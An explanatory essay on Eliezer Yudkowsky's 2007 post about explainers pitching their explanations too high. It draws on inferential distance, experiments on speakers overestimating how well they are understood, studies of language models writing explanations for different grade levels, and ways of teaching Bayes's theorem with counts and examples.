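# "Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!": Yudkowsky's advice on how simply to explain

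## What the post says and how it relates to "Expecting Short Inferential Distances"

*Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!* is a blog post of a few hundred words that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, published on 24 October 2007. He argues that people who explain a difficult subject pitch their explanation several levels of expertise too high, even when they believe they are keeping it simple, so they should aim several levels lower than seems right.

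The post appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others launched it in November 2006 as part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, according to *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice from that month. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, and Yudkowsky later moved to the community site LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's entry *Overcoming Bias*.

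"Aim Low" was the fourth of five posts on failed explanation that Yudkowsky published in just under four days. The archive at GreaterWrong (2007), a site that mirrors LessWrong, has their dates in universal time. *Illusion of Transparency* came first, on 20 October. The illusion of transparency is the tendency to overestimate how clearly others perceive what one means: writers who reread their own sentence already know what they meant by it, while readers have only the words. *Self-Anchoring* followed on 22 October. Self-anchoring means judging another mind by starting from one's own and adjusting too little. Yudkowsky drew both ideas largely from experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues. (Psychologists also speak of the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging what others know.)

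Yudkowsky published "Expecting Short Inferential Distances" late on 22 October. It gives an evolutionary reason why people explain things badly. "Aim Low" followed early on the 24th, and "Double Illusion of Transparency" that night. In the double illusion, explainers think they were clear and also misread a listener's reply as proof of understanding.

### Two explanations that landed too high

Yudkowsky begins with a story he heard from an eminent scientist, whom he later identified as the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Merkle had written a paper about his field at a much lower technical level than usual, thinking it might be useful to academics in other fields, or even reporters. Specialists in his own field ended up citing it more than anything else he had written.

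Merkle was responding to Yudkowsky's story about writing "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning", an online introduction to Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Yudkowsky thought he was writing for elementary school, but his fan mail came from journalists, professors in other fields, and undergraduates whose statistics courses had confused them. These were roughly the readers Merkle had wanted to reach.

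A commenter under the post quoted a problem from the essay to show how far it was above grade-school level. One per cent of women aged forty who go for routine screening have breast cancer. Mammography is positive for 80 per cent of the women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of those without it. How likely is a woman who tests positive to have cancer? Out of 10,000 such women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive, but so do about 950 of the 9,900 healthy women. The probability is therefore 80 out of roughly 1,030, or a little under 8 per cent. Another commenter thought the problem was harder than anything in the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test.

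Yudkowsky replied that he would have had no trouble with it at seven, when he learned to solve systems of equations. This was a clear case of self-anchoring. He had known that other children were worse at mathematics and had allowed for it, but he had "vastly underadjusted".

The post also faults the essay for assuming that the reader knows what a probability is, giving only one example of each idea and setting no exercises. When MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Explainers Shoot High, Aim Low!*, reopened the post for discussion, one reader sketched what a real grade-school version might look like. Every pupil's name goes into a hat, and the child whose name is drawn gets a cookie. If the school has five grades of equal size, what is the chance that a fifth-grader gets it? Another reader replied that fifth-graders would need pictures and many more examples even for this, and that probability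 can be tricky to teach in high school.

### The claim and the correction

Yudkowsky claims that the readers who understand an explanation turn out to have more prior knowledge than its author thought it required, by "several major grades of expertise". He blames the illusion of transparency and self-anchoring. In his view, authors greatly overestimate how much their words help readers, not how intelligent those readers are. He advises explainers, "Aim several major gradations lower, and you may hit your mark." In a postscript, he admits that he needs to work on taking this advice himself.

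Yudkowsky doesn't define how much "several" is or give a scale for comparing his two examples. Merkle wrote for academics outside his field and reached specialists instead, a miss of one level, or two if we count from the reporters. The gap between grade school and university is more like three.

Self-anchoring would in fact lead one to expect unequal misses, as a little arithmetic shows (the formula is an illustration and not Yudkowsky's). Let *E* be the explainer's own level of knowledge and *A* the audience's, and suppose that the explainer covers only a fraction *k* of the distance between them. The explanation then requires a level of

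*E* − *k*(*E* − *A*),

which overshoots the audience by (1 − *k*)(*E* − *A*). The further the audience is from the explainer, the bigger the miss. Take an explainer at level 10, an audience at level 6, and *k* = ½. The explanation lands at 8, two levels too high. Lowering the aim by those two levels, from 6 to 4, only brings it down to 7. To land at 6 the explainer has to aim at 2. If *k* is 0.8 instead, aiming at 5 is enough.

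So the right correction could be larger than the observed miss, which supports Yudkowsky's drastic wording. But this depends entirely on *k*, and neither story gives a value for it. The correction also can't be made in full near the bottom of the scale. For an audience at level 2, the explainer with *k* = ½ would have to aim at −6, where there is no audience. One reader in MinibearRex's discussion asked how far down the advice works, and whether it applies to five-year-olds, chimps, rats or earthworms.

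### The argument from the ancestral band

In his post of 22 October, Yudkowsky had asked why people are so bad at this. An *inferential step* here is one new concept or conclusion that a listener must accept before the next makes sense. *Inferential distance* is the number of such steps between what the listener already accepts and the point being explained.

Yudkowsky's argument starts with hunter-gatherer bands of at most 200 people, who passed on everything by speech and memory. In such a band, he says, everyone shared the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis was the only one who knew its location, but did not have to explain what an oasis was or why drinking water was a good idea. Nobody was more than about one inferential step away from anybody else, so speakers almost never had to explain a concept, and never two at once.

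People who live like this can safely draw harsh conclusions about each other. If a man says something with no obvious support, he is a liar or an idiot, because he can't be drawing on a body of learning that the rest of the band has never heard of. If he fails to see something obvious, he is stupid or being difficult. Yudkowsky suggests that people still react this way, although scientific conclusions may now be a hundred steps from common knowledge. Explainers go back one step when they need to go back two or more, and their listeners expect to see the point in one step.

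His example is a biologist who defends evolution as "the simplest explanation". A physicist finds this a strong argument, having learned a history of science, from Newton to Einstein, in which simple theories win. Someone who hasn't learned that history finds it only mildly interesting, because simplicity has never seemed much help in understanding office politics or fixing a car. They conclude that the biologist is arrogant and in love with an idea. The biologist, whose argument seemed decisive but failed, concludes that nonscientists are idiots. LessWrong's wiki entry on inferential distance says that one might have to explain what counts as evidence, and why some kinds are worth more than others, before presenting any evidence for evolution.

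Yudkowsky says a clear argument has to lay out a path from what the audience already knows or accepts. The explainer traces each idea back to the ideas it rests on until they reach that starting point. They must not give an argument more weight than the audience, at that moment, has reason to give it. Yudkowsky also warns that an explainer who hints at being a dozen steps ahead, or at having special background knowledge, will just seem condescending, because the audience has never heard of inferential distance.

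A commenter at the time doubted the premise about the band, pointing to present-day isolated cultures in which shamans train for years. Later fieldwork partly supports this doubt. Salali, Chaudhary and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge-sharing networks in hunter-gatherers and the evolution of cumulative culture*, asked 219 BaYaka people in four camps in the Republic of Congo how they used 33 plants. The odds that two people reported the same medicinal use were 61 per cent higher for spouses and 57 per cent higher for a mother and her child, but only 6 per cent higher for people who lived in the same camp. For uses tied to foraging and social beliefs, the odds were 84 per cent higher for people in the same camp, and being related made no detectable difference.

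The claim that "all background knowledge is universal knowledge" is therefore too strong, but this weakens the argument less than it seems to. A BaYaka woman who has never heard that a certain bark treats coughs presumably knows what bark, coughs and medicine are, so she is one inferential step away and a neighbour could tell her in a sentence. The shaman is a better counterexample, if his training really does build concept upon concept.

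The picture of a closed band is also too strict. Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, interviewed Ache people in Paraguay and Hadza people in Tanzania about their dealings with randomly chosen adults across many bands. They estimate that a man in either group watches more than 300 other men make tools in his lifetime. This may even support Yudkowsky's argument, since people who mix that much would tend to hold ideas in common across a wider area. Neither study can establish what the ancestors of modern humans were like, and neither tests the last step in his argument, that life in bands led to an inherited habit of expecting short inferential distances.

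### When the listener is right to balk

The listener makes a mistake too, by taking a long inferential distance for a bad argument. Someone who hears an expert make a leap and thinks "that doesn't follow" may simply lack the background knowledge to follow it. The sensible response is to ask for the missing steps before deciding that there aren't any.

But commenters under *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* also gave reasons for siding with the listener. One observed that believing people who claim to be many steps ahead leaves you open to humbug, because humbug and discovery look alike from a distance. Another pointed out that long arguments are more fragile. If each step is sound with probability *p*, independently of the others, then a chain of *n* steps is sound with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95 per cent a step, a chain of twelve steps is sound about 54 per cent of the time, and a chain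 of a hundred less than 1 per cent. Established sciences avoid this problem because people have tested many of the intermediate conclusions separately. A newcomer usually can't see those tests, so the doubts are partly reasonable. An explainer who wants to answer them has to show why each step holds as well as what it is.

### What each post contributes

Yudkowsky labelled "Aim Low" a follow-up to "Expecting Short Inferential Distances". The earlier post suggests why explanations fail and describes a good one as a path without missing steps. The later post is about how much simpler to make an explanation.

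The claim that explainers overshoot by several grades does not follow from the claim that people expect every inferential distance to be one step. If they do expect one step, their error is the true distance minus one. That might be a step or two for a biologist talking to a physicist, and dozens for the same biologist talking to someone who has never thought about what makes evidence good. The ancestral argument gives no reason for the error to be several grades in every case, and steps don't convert to grades at a fixed rate. A grade of schooling might contain hundreds of new concepts, only three of which matter for the point at hand. The figure of several grades comes only from the two anecdotes. The advice itself rests on the illusion of transparency and self-anchoring, so it could still hold if the story about hunter-gatherers were wrong.

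A writer can follow either of the two instructions without following the other. A writer could put the case for evolution in words a ten-year-old knows and still skip a step by resting it on "it's the simplest explanation". A graduate textbook may include every step its readers need but use vocabulary that almost no one else would understand. Lowering the level helps with missing steps mainly because it makes the writer imagine a reader who would be confused by them.

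### How much two successes can show

The anecdotes are weak evidence for a general claim about explainers. There are only two, and both are about pieces that did unusually well, which is why their authors were swapping stories about them. The post gives no example of someone who aimed low and failed, or who aimed at the usual level and reached the right readers.

The evidence about who understood these explanations also leaves out many readers. Merkle judged his paper's audience partly by citations, which come only from people who write papers, so a thousand reporters could have learned from it without being counted. Yudkowsky relied on fan mail, which comes from satisfied readers and rarely from nine-year-olds. He later admitted, in *Double Illusion of Transparency*, that grade-school students did not understand his explanation, but there is no similar check for Merkle. The post names neither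 Merkle's paper nor its subject. One commenter guessed that it was "Secure communications over insecure channels", from 1978, which has few equations and a conversational tone. That paper ranked only eighth among Merkle's works by citations when the commenter looked, which fits the story badly. If the guess is right, specialists had another reason to cite the paper, since Merkle wrote it alongside his breakthrough work on public-key cryptography.

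Most importantly, a popular explanation isn't necessarily understood. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer wrote that one of Yudkowsky's essays "helped me grok, or gave me the illusion of grokking, Bayes's Theorem". A reader with only the illusion could write an equally grateful letter. Yudkowsky conceded to a commenter that he had also overshot in a second way. He had expected readers who understood a single Bayesian calculation to go on to the whole Bayesian view of probability as degree of belief, and he now thought the essay should have promised only the rule. Even an admiring reader who could do the mammography problem might have missed what he most wanted to convey. Finding out how often that happens would require asking explainers how well they think they did, and then testing their listeners.

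## Do explainers overestimate how well they are understood?

*Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), by the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly, tested whether speakers overestimate how well they are understood. Yudkowsky cites it in *Illusion of Transparency*. The study used 40 pairs of people, most of them undergraduates. One person in each pair read out sixteen ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", where either Angela or the man might have had the gun. The speaker tried to convey the meaning that the experimenters had assigned, and the listener guessed which meaning was intended. The speaker then judged whether the listener had understood.

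Speakers thought they had been understood 72 per cent of the time, according to the Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper. Listeners actually understood them 61 per cent of the time, and guessing between the two meanings would have been right about 50 per cent of the time. The speakers overestimated how often they were understood even though the experimenters had warned them that the sentences were ambiguous.

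The newspaper also reports that speakers who thought they had got through were wrong 46 per cent of the time. *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, an article by Schonwlad from the university's news office, gives the same figure and puts the opposite error at 12 per cent. These figures fit together only if they mean that speakers believed they had succeeded in 46 per cent of the cases where the listener misunderstood, and believed they had failed in 12 per cent of the cases where the listener understood. That gives 0.46 × 39 + 0.88 × 61, or 72 per cent, which matches the overall share of cases in which speakers thought they had succeeded. So speakers failed to notice nearly half of the misunderstandings.

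### What the overhearers got right

Keysar and Henly then told 37 other people what each speaker had meant and played them recordings of the speakers. These overhearers guessed that the listeners had understood 56 per cent of the time, slightly below the true figure.

The curse of knowledge, the simplest explanation of the speakers' error, can't fully account for it. The overhearers also knew what each sentence was supposed to mean, yet they did not overestimate how well it was understood. Something about trying to convey the message, and not only knowing it, must contribute to the error.

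Keysar suggested several possible reasons why speakers overestimate how well they are understood. Speaking takes effort, which may leave less attention for judging whether the listener has understood. Speakers also know which pauses and stresses they have used, and may assume that these made their meaning clear. They overestimated more when the ambiguity was in the grammar than when it was in a single word, such as "letter". Henly attributed this to speakers realising that intonation could not show whether they meant a letter of the alphabet or one in the post. Keysar also compared speakers to people who prefer lottery tickets with numbers they chose themselves.

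The comparison is imperfect because listeners sat facing the speakers, while the overhearers had only a recording, which might have made them more pessimistic about what a listener could pick up. The result shows that knowing the message isn't enough to make people overestimate how well it is understood. But expertise might still have that effect, since an expert who has spent twenty years on a subject is very different from an overhearer who knows the meaning of one sentence.

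### How large the gap can get

The speakers' error was far larger in a better-known experiment from 1990. Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while someone else tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would name half of the songs, as Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* recounts. Listeners named 3 out of 120. Tappers hear the tune in their heads as they tap, while listeners hear only knocks. The experiment has become a favourite illustration of the curse of knowledge, but the task removes nearly everything a listener could use to name the song, so we can't use it to estimate how far a writer with a whole page of words will go wrong.

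In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), Lau and colleagues also measured how well listeners thought they had understood. They had 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers sit back to back. The speaker in each pair said twelve phrases, each with four possible meanings. "What have you been up to?" could be a friendly question, a hint that the other person had been unfaithful, a suspicion that they were planning a surprise, or anger that they were half an hour late. Both people had an incentive to succeed. Listeners picked the right meaning 44 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Speakers thought the figure was 70 per cent, and listeners thought it was 85 per cent.

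The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese, giving them the phrases and the possible meanings in English.

| Listeners | Right meaning | Speakers' estimate | Listeners' own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Mandarin speakers | 44% | 70% | 85% |
| Americans with no Chinese | 35% | 50% | 65% |

The Americans did better than chance, presumably because some tones of voice carry across languages. The speakers allowed for the language barrier by lowering their estimate of understanding by 20 points, though actual understanding fell by only 9. But their estimate had started so high that they still overestimated it by 15 points.

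Participants could answer only yes or no for each phrase, which may have inflated these gaps. A listener who is 60 per cent sure of each answer, and is right 60 per cent of the time, could say yes twelve times out of twelve and appear to claim a perfect score. But people who say yes only when they are more likely to be right than wrong should be right in more than half of those cases. Mandarin-speaking listeners were wrong in 54 per cent of the cases where they said yes, and the Americans in 62 per cent, so the listeners really were overconfident. The speakers were wrong in half of the cases where they thought a Mandarin speaker had understood, and in 62 per cent of those where they thought an American had.

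Keysar and Henly's gap of 11 points is less secure evidence of overestimation, because sensible yes-or-no judgements could produce a gap of that size. By the arithmetic above, their speakers were right about three times in four when they thought they had succeeded. But such judgements don't easily explain why the overhearers' figure was 16 points lower.

The listeners' error is a second reason why the curse of knowledge can't be the whole cause, since a listener trying to work out what someone meant has no privileged knowledge. Lau and colleagues suggest that general overconfidence also plays a part, and that people develop it because they seldom find out that they misunderstood.

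None of these experiments let the listener ask a question, so they model essays and lectures better than conversation. But conversation between professionals can fail in the same way. Lau and colleagues describe a 2010 hospital study by Chang and colleagues, in which interns going off duty briefed the interns taking over. For 60 per cent of patients, the incoming intern did not identify the piece of information that the departing intern considered most important, though both groups thought the briefings had gone well. The interns had much the same training, so a difference in expertise is unlikely to have been the main cause.

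### Familiar words, false confidence

Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) found in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* that listeners became worse judges of their own understanding when they had more to work with. They played ambiguous sentences to 116 Italians, either in Spanish or in a Chinese dialect from northern Jiangsu, and supplied an Italian translation of the words in both cases, so that the listeners had to guess only the speaker's intention. With Spanish, the Italians chose the right intention 40 per cent of the time and believed they had done so 80 per cent of the time. With the Chinese dialect, they were right 26 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and believed they were right 54 per cent of the time.

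The pattern held when the researchers swapped the roles of the two languages. Among 296 Mandarin speakers, those who heard the Jiangsu dialect thought they had understood 83 per cent of the sentences, against 77 per cent for those who heard Spanish. The dialect group actually got 30 per cent right and the Spanish group 32 per cent. Native Spanish speakers tested on the same Spanish recordings got 42 per cent right but thought they had got 89 per cent. They were hardly better than the Italians at identifying the speaker's intention but were more confident.

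Ren and colleagues did not test whether this carries over from languages to explanations. If it does, replacing technical terms with everyday ones might make readers feel that they understand without making them understand much more. Fan mail like Yudkowsky's would then be even weaker evidence that an explanation had worked.

Researchers have found that American, Chinese, Italian and Spanish participants overestimate how well they are understood. This fits Yudkowsky's story about ancestral bands, in which the habit is inherited, but it fits equally well with people everywhere learning the habit from conversations in which nobody checks for understanding. None of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations.

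### Does knowing more make it worse?

The advice to aim low also depends on self-anchoring, for which the replications are mixed. *Can the curse of knowing be lifted?* (Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues, 2020) repeated an experiment by Keysar on the illusion of transparency and one by Epley and colleagues on self-anchoring, and found both effects again. Asking participants to concentrate on the other person's point of view, before or during the task, did not reduce either effect.

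A more famous result has fared worse. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007), Susan Birch and Paul Bloom told adults about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue box and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another box and rearranges the boxes, so that a red one stands where the blue one had been. Participants who knew the violin was in the red box put the chance that Vicki would look in the red box first at 34 per cent. Those who knew only that it had been moved to another box put that chance at 23 per cent.

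Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (*Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, 2014) ran the task seven times with about 3,000 people in total. They found a difference in the same direction but less than half as large (0.20 standard deviations instead of 0.47). The original study, with about 50 people per group, had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that small. FORRT's public record of replications lists a single attempt, which failed (*The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*). That attempt comes from Boyce, Mathur and Frank (*Eleven years of student replication projects provide evidence on the correlates*, 2023), a collection of 176 student replications, about half of which succeeded. However, Farrar and Ostojić (*Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, 2018) report a reliable effect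 across three experiments with some 1,300 people.

The effect in the violin task is probably real but small. Nobody in that task explains anything, so a small effect there does not undo the findings about speakers. But it is evidence against treating the curse of knowledge as a severe handicap that automatically causes large failures of explanation.

Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, tracked how people's estimates of what others know changed as they learned, which is closer to an explainer's situation. They gave 131 students 40 trivia questions. After answering each one, the student saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. Over three rounds of the same questions, the students' own scores rose from 43 to 88 per cent, and their average estimate for others rose from 53 to 57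 per cent. A separate group of 100 students actually got 44 per cent right.

They also got worse at telling which questions others would find hard. The correlation between estimated and real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49. In the first round, a student could judge a question by whether the answer came to mind and how long it took. By the third round nearly every answer came quickly, so speed was little help in judging how hard others would find the question. The students relied less on their own experience as it became less useful, and when the researchers reduced that reliance further, the estimates did not improve. Tullis and Feder conclude that people who have learned something misjudge novices because they lack good clues about them, not because they rely too heavily on their own experience.

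This difference from Yudkowsky's diagnosis matters for his advice, because an explainer who merely adjusts too little can fix the problem by adjusting more, while one who can no longer tell which parts are hard may simplify the wrong ones. Teachers seem to have the same trouble. Tullis and Feder cite several studies in which teachers overestimated what their students knew, across a range of ages and subjects.

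### Do explanations hit their intended grade?

If a speaker is 26 points too optimistic, we can't tell from that how many grades too high the explanation was. An explanation pitched half a grade too high could lose nearly everyone in a class where all the students know the same things, while one pitched three grades too high might lose only a few people in a mixed audience. Testing the post's claim would require comparing the intended level of an explanation with the level it reached, which means finding out how much the readers who understand it already knew.

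The nearest attempts use language models as the explainers. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 answer 400 "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. People acting as educators then judged which reader each answer suited, without knowing which the model had been aiming at. Their judgements matched the intended level about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. For answers that the researchers had picked from web pages, forums and journals, covering 40 questions, the figure was 79 per cent. That result shows that people can recognise a suitable text, but not whether they can write one.

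The judges thought most answers were at a high-school level, so answers for young pupils tended to be too hard and answers for graduates too easy. Aiming lower would have helped the pupils but hurt the graduates.

A readability formula suggests that GPT-4 overshot its readers by about as much as Yudkowsky had in mind. Its answers for elementary readers, who had schooling up to about fourth grade, averaged 54 on a scale where higher means easier. By the usual conversion, that is text for the last years of high school. But the formula only counts the length of words and sentences, and the human judges rated many of the same answers more favorably.

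In a second study, Joshi and colleagues asked adults at each level of education whether an answer told them something new and connected with what they already knew. GPT-4 did worst with physics graduates, who found an informative answer at their level for only 19 per cent of questions. The adults were reporting their own impressions, though, and the experiments on listeners give some reason to doubt those.

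That version of GPT-4 is now more than three years old. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (Acharya, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested four later models on science and mathematics from Nepal's curriculum for grades 5 to 10. Evaluators who knew the curriculum judged, among other things, whether each answer was correct and whether its language was clear and suited the grade. All four models reached the correct solution more than 95 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 failed on clarity in 9 or 10 per cent of answers, and Kimi K2 in 22.5 per cent.

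Fifth-grade mathematics, the easiest subject in the set, received the lowest overall marks. Acharya and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to simplify for young children. But the marks were low partly because they also cover whether examples suit Nepal, and Kimi K2 failed that criterion 39 per cent of the time in fifth-grade mathematics. Science marks did not drop comparably for the youngest pupils.

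In the newest test, *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and others to answer 98 scientific questions at five levels, from college student to senior researcher. The best model increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step for only 46 per cent of questions. When the levels ran from child to expert instead, the best model did so for 80 per cent. Most failures came at the top of the range. Every model used more unfamiliar words for a teenager than for a child at least 98 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.1 used more for an expert than for a graduate student only 37 per cent of the time. So these models can make an answer for a child simpler than one for a teenager, but nobody checked whether a child could follow it.

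The trivia experiment allows a rough guess at how far human explainers might miss. By the third round, the students could answer 88 per cent of the questions and the novices 44 per cent, but the students guessed that the novices could answer 57 per cent. Their guess covered 31 of the 44 points between themselves and the novices, so *k*, the fraction of the distance that an explainer allows for, was about 0.7. Percentages of trivia questions aren't grades, and the students' guesses were already 9 points too high in the first round. But if the same fraction applied to schooling, a specialist ten grades above the audience would aim three grades too high, and one two grades above it would aim a little more than half a grade too high. An error of "several grades" would then be about right for a professor writing for children, but far too large for one writing for graduate students in the next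 department.

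## How to aim lower and check the result

Explainers can't tell in advance how far they will overshoot, or which parts readers will find hard, so they have to find out from readers. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one real person to write for.
2. List what that person already knows and accepts.
3. Trace each idea in the explanation back to the ideas it rests on, until every chain ends in something on the list.
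4. Give each idea several examples and an exercise.
5. Test the draft on people like the chosen reader, and rewrite the parts where they fail.

A cousin who left school at sixteen is a better target reader than "the general public", because the writer can ask whether the cousin knows what a percentage is.

Arbital, a website for explanations that Yudkowsky worked on, had software for the third step. The software found a page that taught the concept a reader wanted to learn, then pages that taught that page's prerequisites, and so on, skipping whatever the reader already knew. It then ordered the pages so that each came after its prerequisites. A writer can do this on paper. For example, the formula for the mammography problem requires conditional probability, which requires probability and the idea of looking at only part of a group. Both of those require fractions. If the reader is comfortable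 with fractions, the explanation can start there.

The hard part is noticing that a prerequisite exists. A teacher commenting on *Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!* admitted to skipping anything they had known for a long time and mentioning only what they had learned most recently.

### Can a language model find what experts leave out?

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to identify what maths tutors do but don't describe. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to a pupil's mistake and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older model, 320 tutoring conversations that included experts' replies, and asked it to work out the experts' steps. People who had never tutored maths then studied either the interview-based guide or GPT-4o's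 guide and wrote replies to pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o marked the replies out of ten for usefulness and caring.

Novices with no guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those with the tutors' own guide scored 0.43 below them, and those with the model's guide scored 0.09 above them.

The gain over the tutors' guide came from more caring replies, however, and the two guides did not differ reliably in usefulness. The model's guide told novices to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60 per cent of their replies opened with something like "Great job". The tutors' guide listed encouragement as one of ten options. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tips from university and college teaching pages did about as well overall as the model's guide, though the model's guide did better on usefulness. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more.

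So a model can spot habits that experts forget to mention, but this experiment gives little reason to think it can find a missing concept. Without a model, writers can record themselves explaining the subject to someone, then look for anything they said aloud but left out of the draft.

### One problem at three levels

The hardest version of the mammography problem uses Bayes's theorem in symbols, where P(A|B) means the probability of A given that B is true:

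P(cancer|positive) = P(positive|cancer) × P(cancer) ÷ [P(positive|cancer) × P(cancer) + P(positive|no cancer) × P(no cancer)]

= (0.80 × 0.01) ÷ (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

The earlier example of 10,000 women, in which 80 of roughly 1,030 positive tests are true positives, is easier to follow. The calculation is the same, but the reader can see what each number refers to.

The hat full of pupils' names, from the discussion that MinibearRex opened, is an even simpler example. The commenter who suggested it added a second question, in which all the first-graders are boys, all the fifth-graders are girls, and the other grades are half and half. If the teacher reveals that the name belongs to a girl, the chance that she is in fifth grade rises from one in five to two in five. With 20 children in each of the five grades, 20 of the 50 girls are in fifth grade.

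| Version | What the reader must already know | What the reader won't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Decimals, algebra, the meaning of "the probability of A given B" | Why the formula works |
| 10,000 women | Division, what a screening test is and that it can be wrong, that imaginary women can stand for one woman's chances | The general rule |
| Names in a hat | Counting, simple fractions, that every name is equally likely to come out | What happens when the condition is rare or the test misses cases |

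Pupils learn less from the hat version than from the original problem. Every fifth-grader is a girl, so nothing corresponds to the 20 per cent of cancers that mammography misses. Fifth-graders are also common, at one child in five, so pupils wouldn't discover the main surprise of the original problem, which is that most positive tests for a rare disease are false alarms.

But it makes one point clearer than the original does, since a child can easily see that all the fifth-graders are girls while many of the girls are not fifth-graders. Most doctors miss the equivalent point about mammography, according to *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, an abridged version of Yudkowsky's essay. Only about 15 per cent of them get the answer right, and most put the chance of cancer after a positive test at 70 to 80 per cent. They mistake the share of cancer patients who test positive for the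 share of people with positive tests who have cancer.

A pupil who has managed the hat could move on to an example from Hendrickson's *Bayes For Everyone*. Hendrickson teaches Bayes' theorem to middle-schoolers and thinks mammograms are too far from their concerns. In his example, someone hidden in a bush throws a perfect spiral with an American football. The thrower is either one of the country's 1,500 professional players, all of whom can do this, or one of its 1.5 million maths teachers, 1 per cent of whom can. That makes 1,500 players and 15,000 teachers, so the chance that the thrower is a player is one in eleven. This example includes rarity, which the hat version left out. Hendrickson draws the groups as shaded boxes instead of writing an equation, but he gives no test results.

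### How much do counts help?

*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which about 4 per cent of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems when the numbers were given as percentages, and 24 per cent when they were given as counts.

Diagrams help too. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, participants who read plain text got 6 per cent of answers right with percentages and 42 per cent with counts. Adding a tree diagram that split the group into branches raised these figures to 22 and 60 per cent. The median time for a correct answer was about ten minutes with percentages in plain text and three minutes with a tree of counts.

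West and Brase (2023), in *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, found an even larger difference among 399 undergraduates and 429 adults recruited online. At most 1.5 per cent of any group solved the problem when it was presented in percentages, compared with 27 to 40 per cent when it was presented in counts. But everyone had to answer in counts, which probably made the task harder for people who had read percentages.

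It also seems more efficient for the writer to convert percentages into counts than to teach readers to do it. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, students had an hour's training in this conversion. Afterwards, their results with percentages were no better than the results with ready-made counts before any training.

Even when problems were stated in counts, three quarters of the people in the meta-analysis could not solve them. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people turned the counts back into probabilities and then failed to solve the problem. They may have learned in school that problems about chance require probabilities. If so, the list of what a reader already knows should include habits that will get in the way.

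Yudkowsky used counts in his essay and called it "an excruciatingly gentle introduction", yet one LessWrong user wrote in *Trouble with Bayes Theorem?* that they had read it five times and still didn't understand it. The faults he later listed suggest why. A reader with only one example of an idea can't tell which details matter, but has a better chance after seeing the same reasoning in a clinic, a school and a football game. The lack of exercises hurt readers, several of whom complained about it, and also meant that Yudkowsky couldn't see who had understood.

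### Why praise is poor feedback

Robin Hanson replied under Yudkowsky's post that the best way to correct one's aim is to get feedback from people at the target level, as teachers often do. Yudkowsky agreed, but in his next post, *Double Illusion of Transparency*, he warned that self-anchoring might also lead explainers to see more understanding in the feedback than is there.

In December 2002, Yudkowsky was telling people in an online chat that words are a disguised form of Bayesian inference, and one listener couldn't follow. This worried him because the man was an enthusiast who went around repeating Yudkowsky's phrase that Bayes was "the secret of the universe". Yudkowsky took him aside and explained the prerequisites. When that failed, he went further back, to Bayes's theorem.

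The man could not work out how likely a yellow fruit is to be a banana. He kept confusing this with how likely a banana is to be yellow. When the man had repeated Yudkowsky's sentences in a slightly different order, Yudkowsky had taken this as proof that he had taught him something. Yudkowsky concluded that he had to start again from the foundations, and he wrote the "Intuitive Explanation".

Feedback did finally expose the problem, so the story doesn't refute Hanson. But it shows that feedback helps only if people who misunderstood respond differently from people who understood. Both kinds of listener can call Bayes the secret of the universe, and a polite one, such as a lawmaker at a briefing, may do so without understanding any of the explanation. Asking listeners whether they understood is not much better, given how much they overestimated their understanding in the experiments by Lau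 and colleagues.

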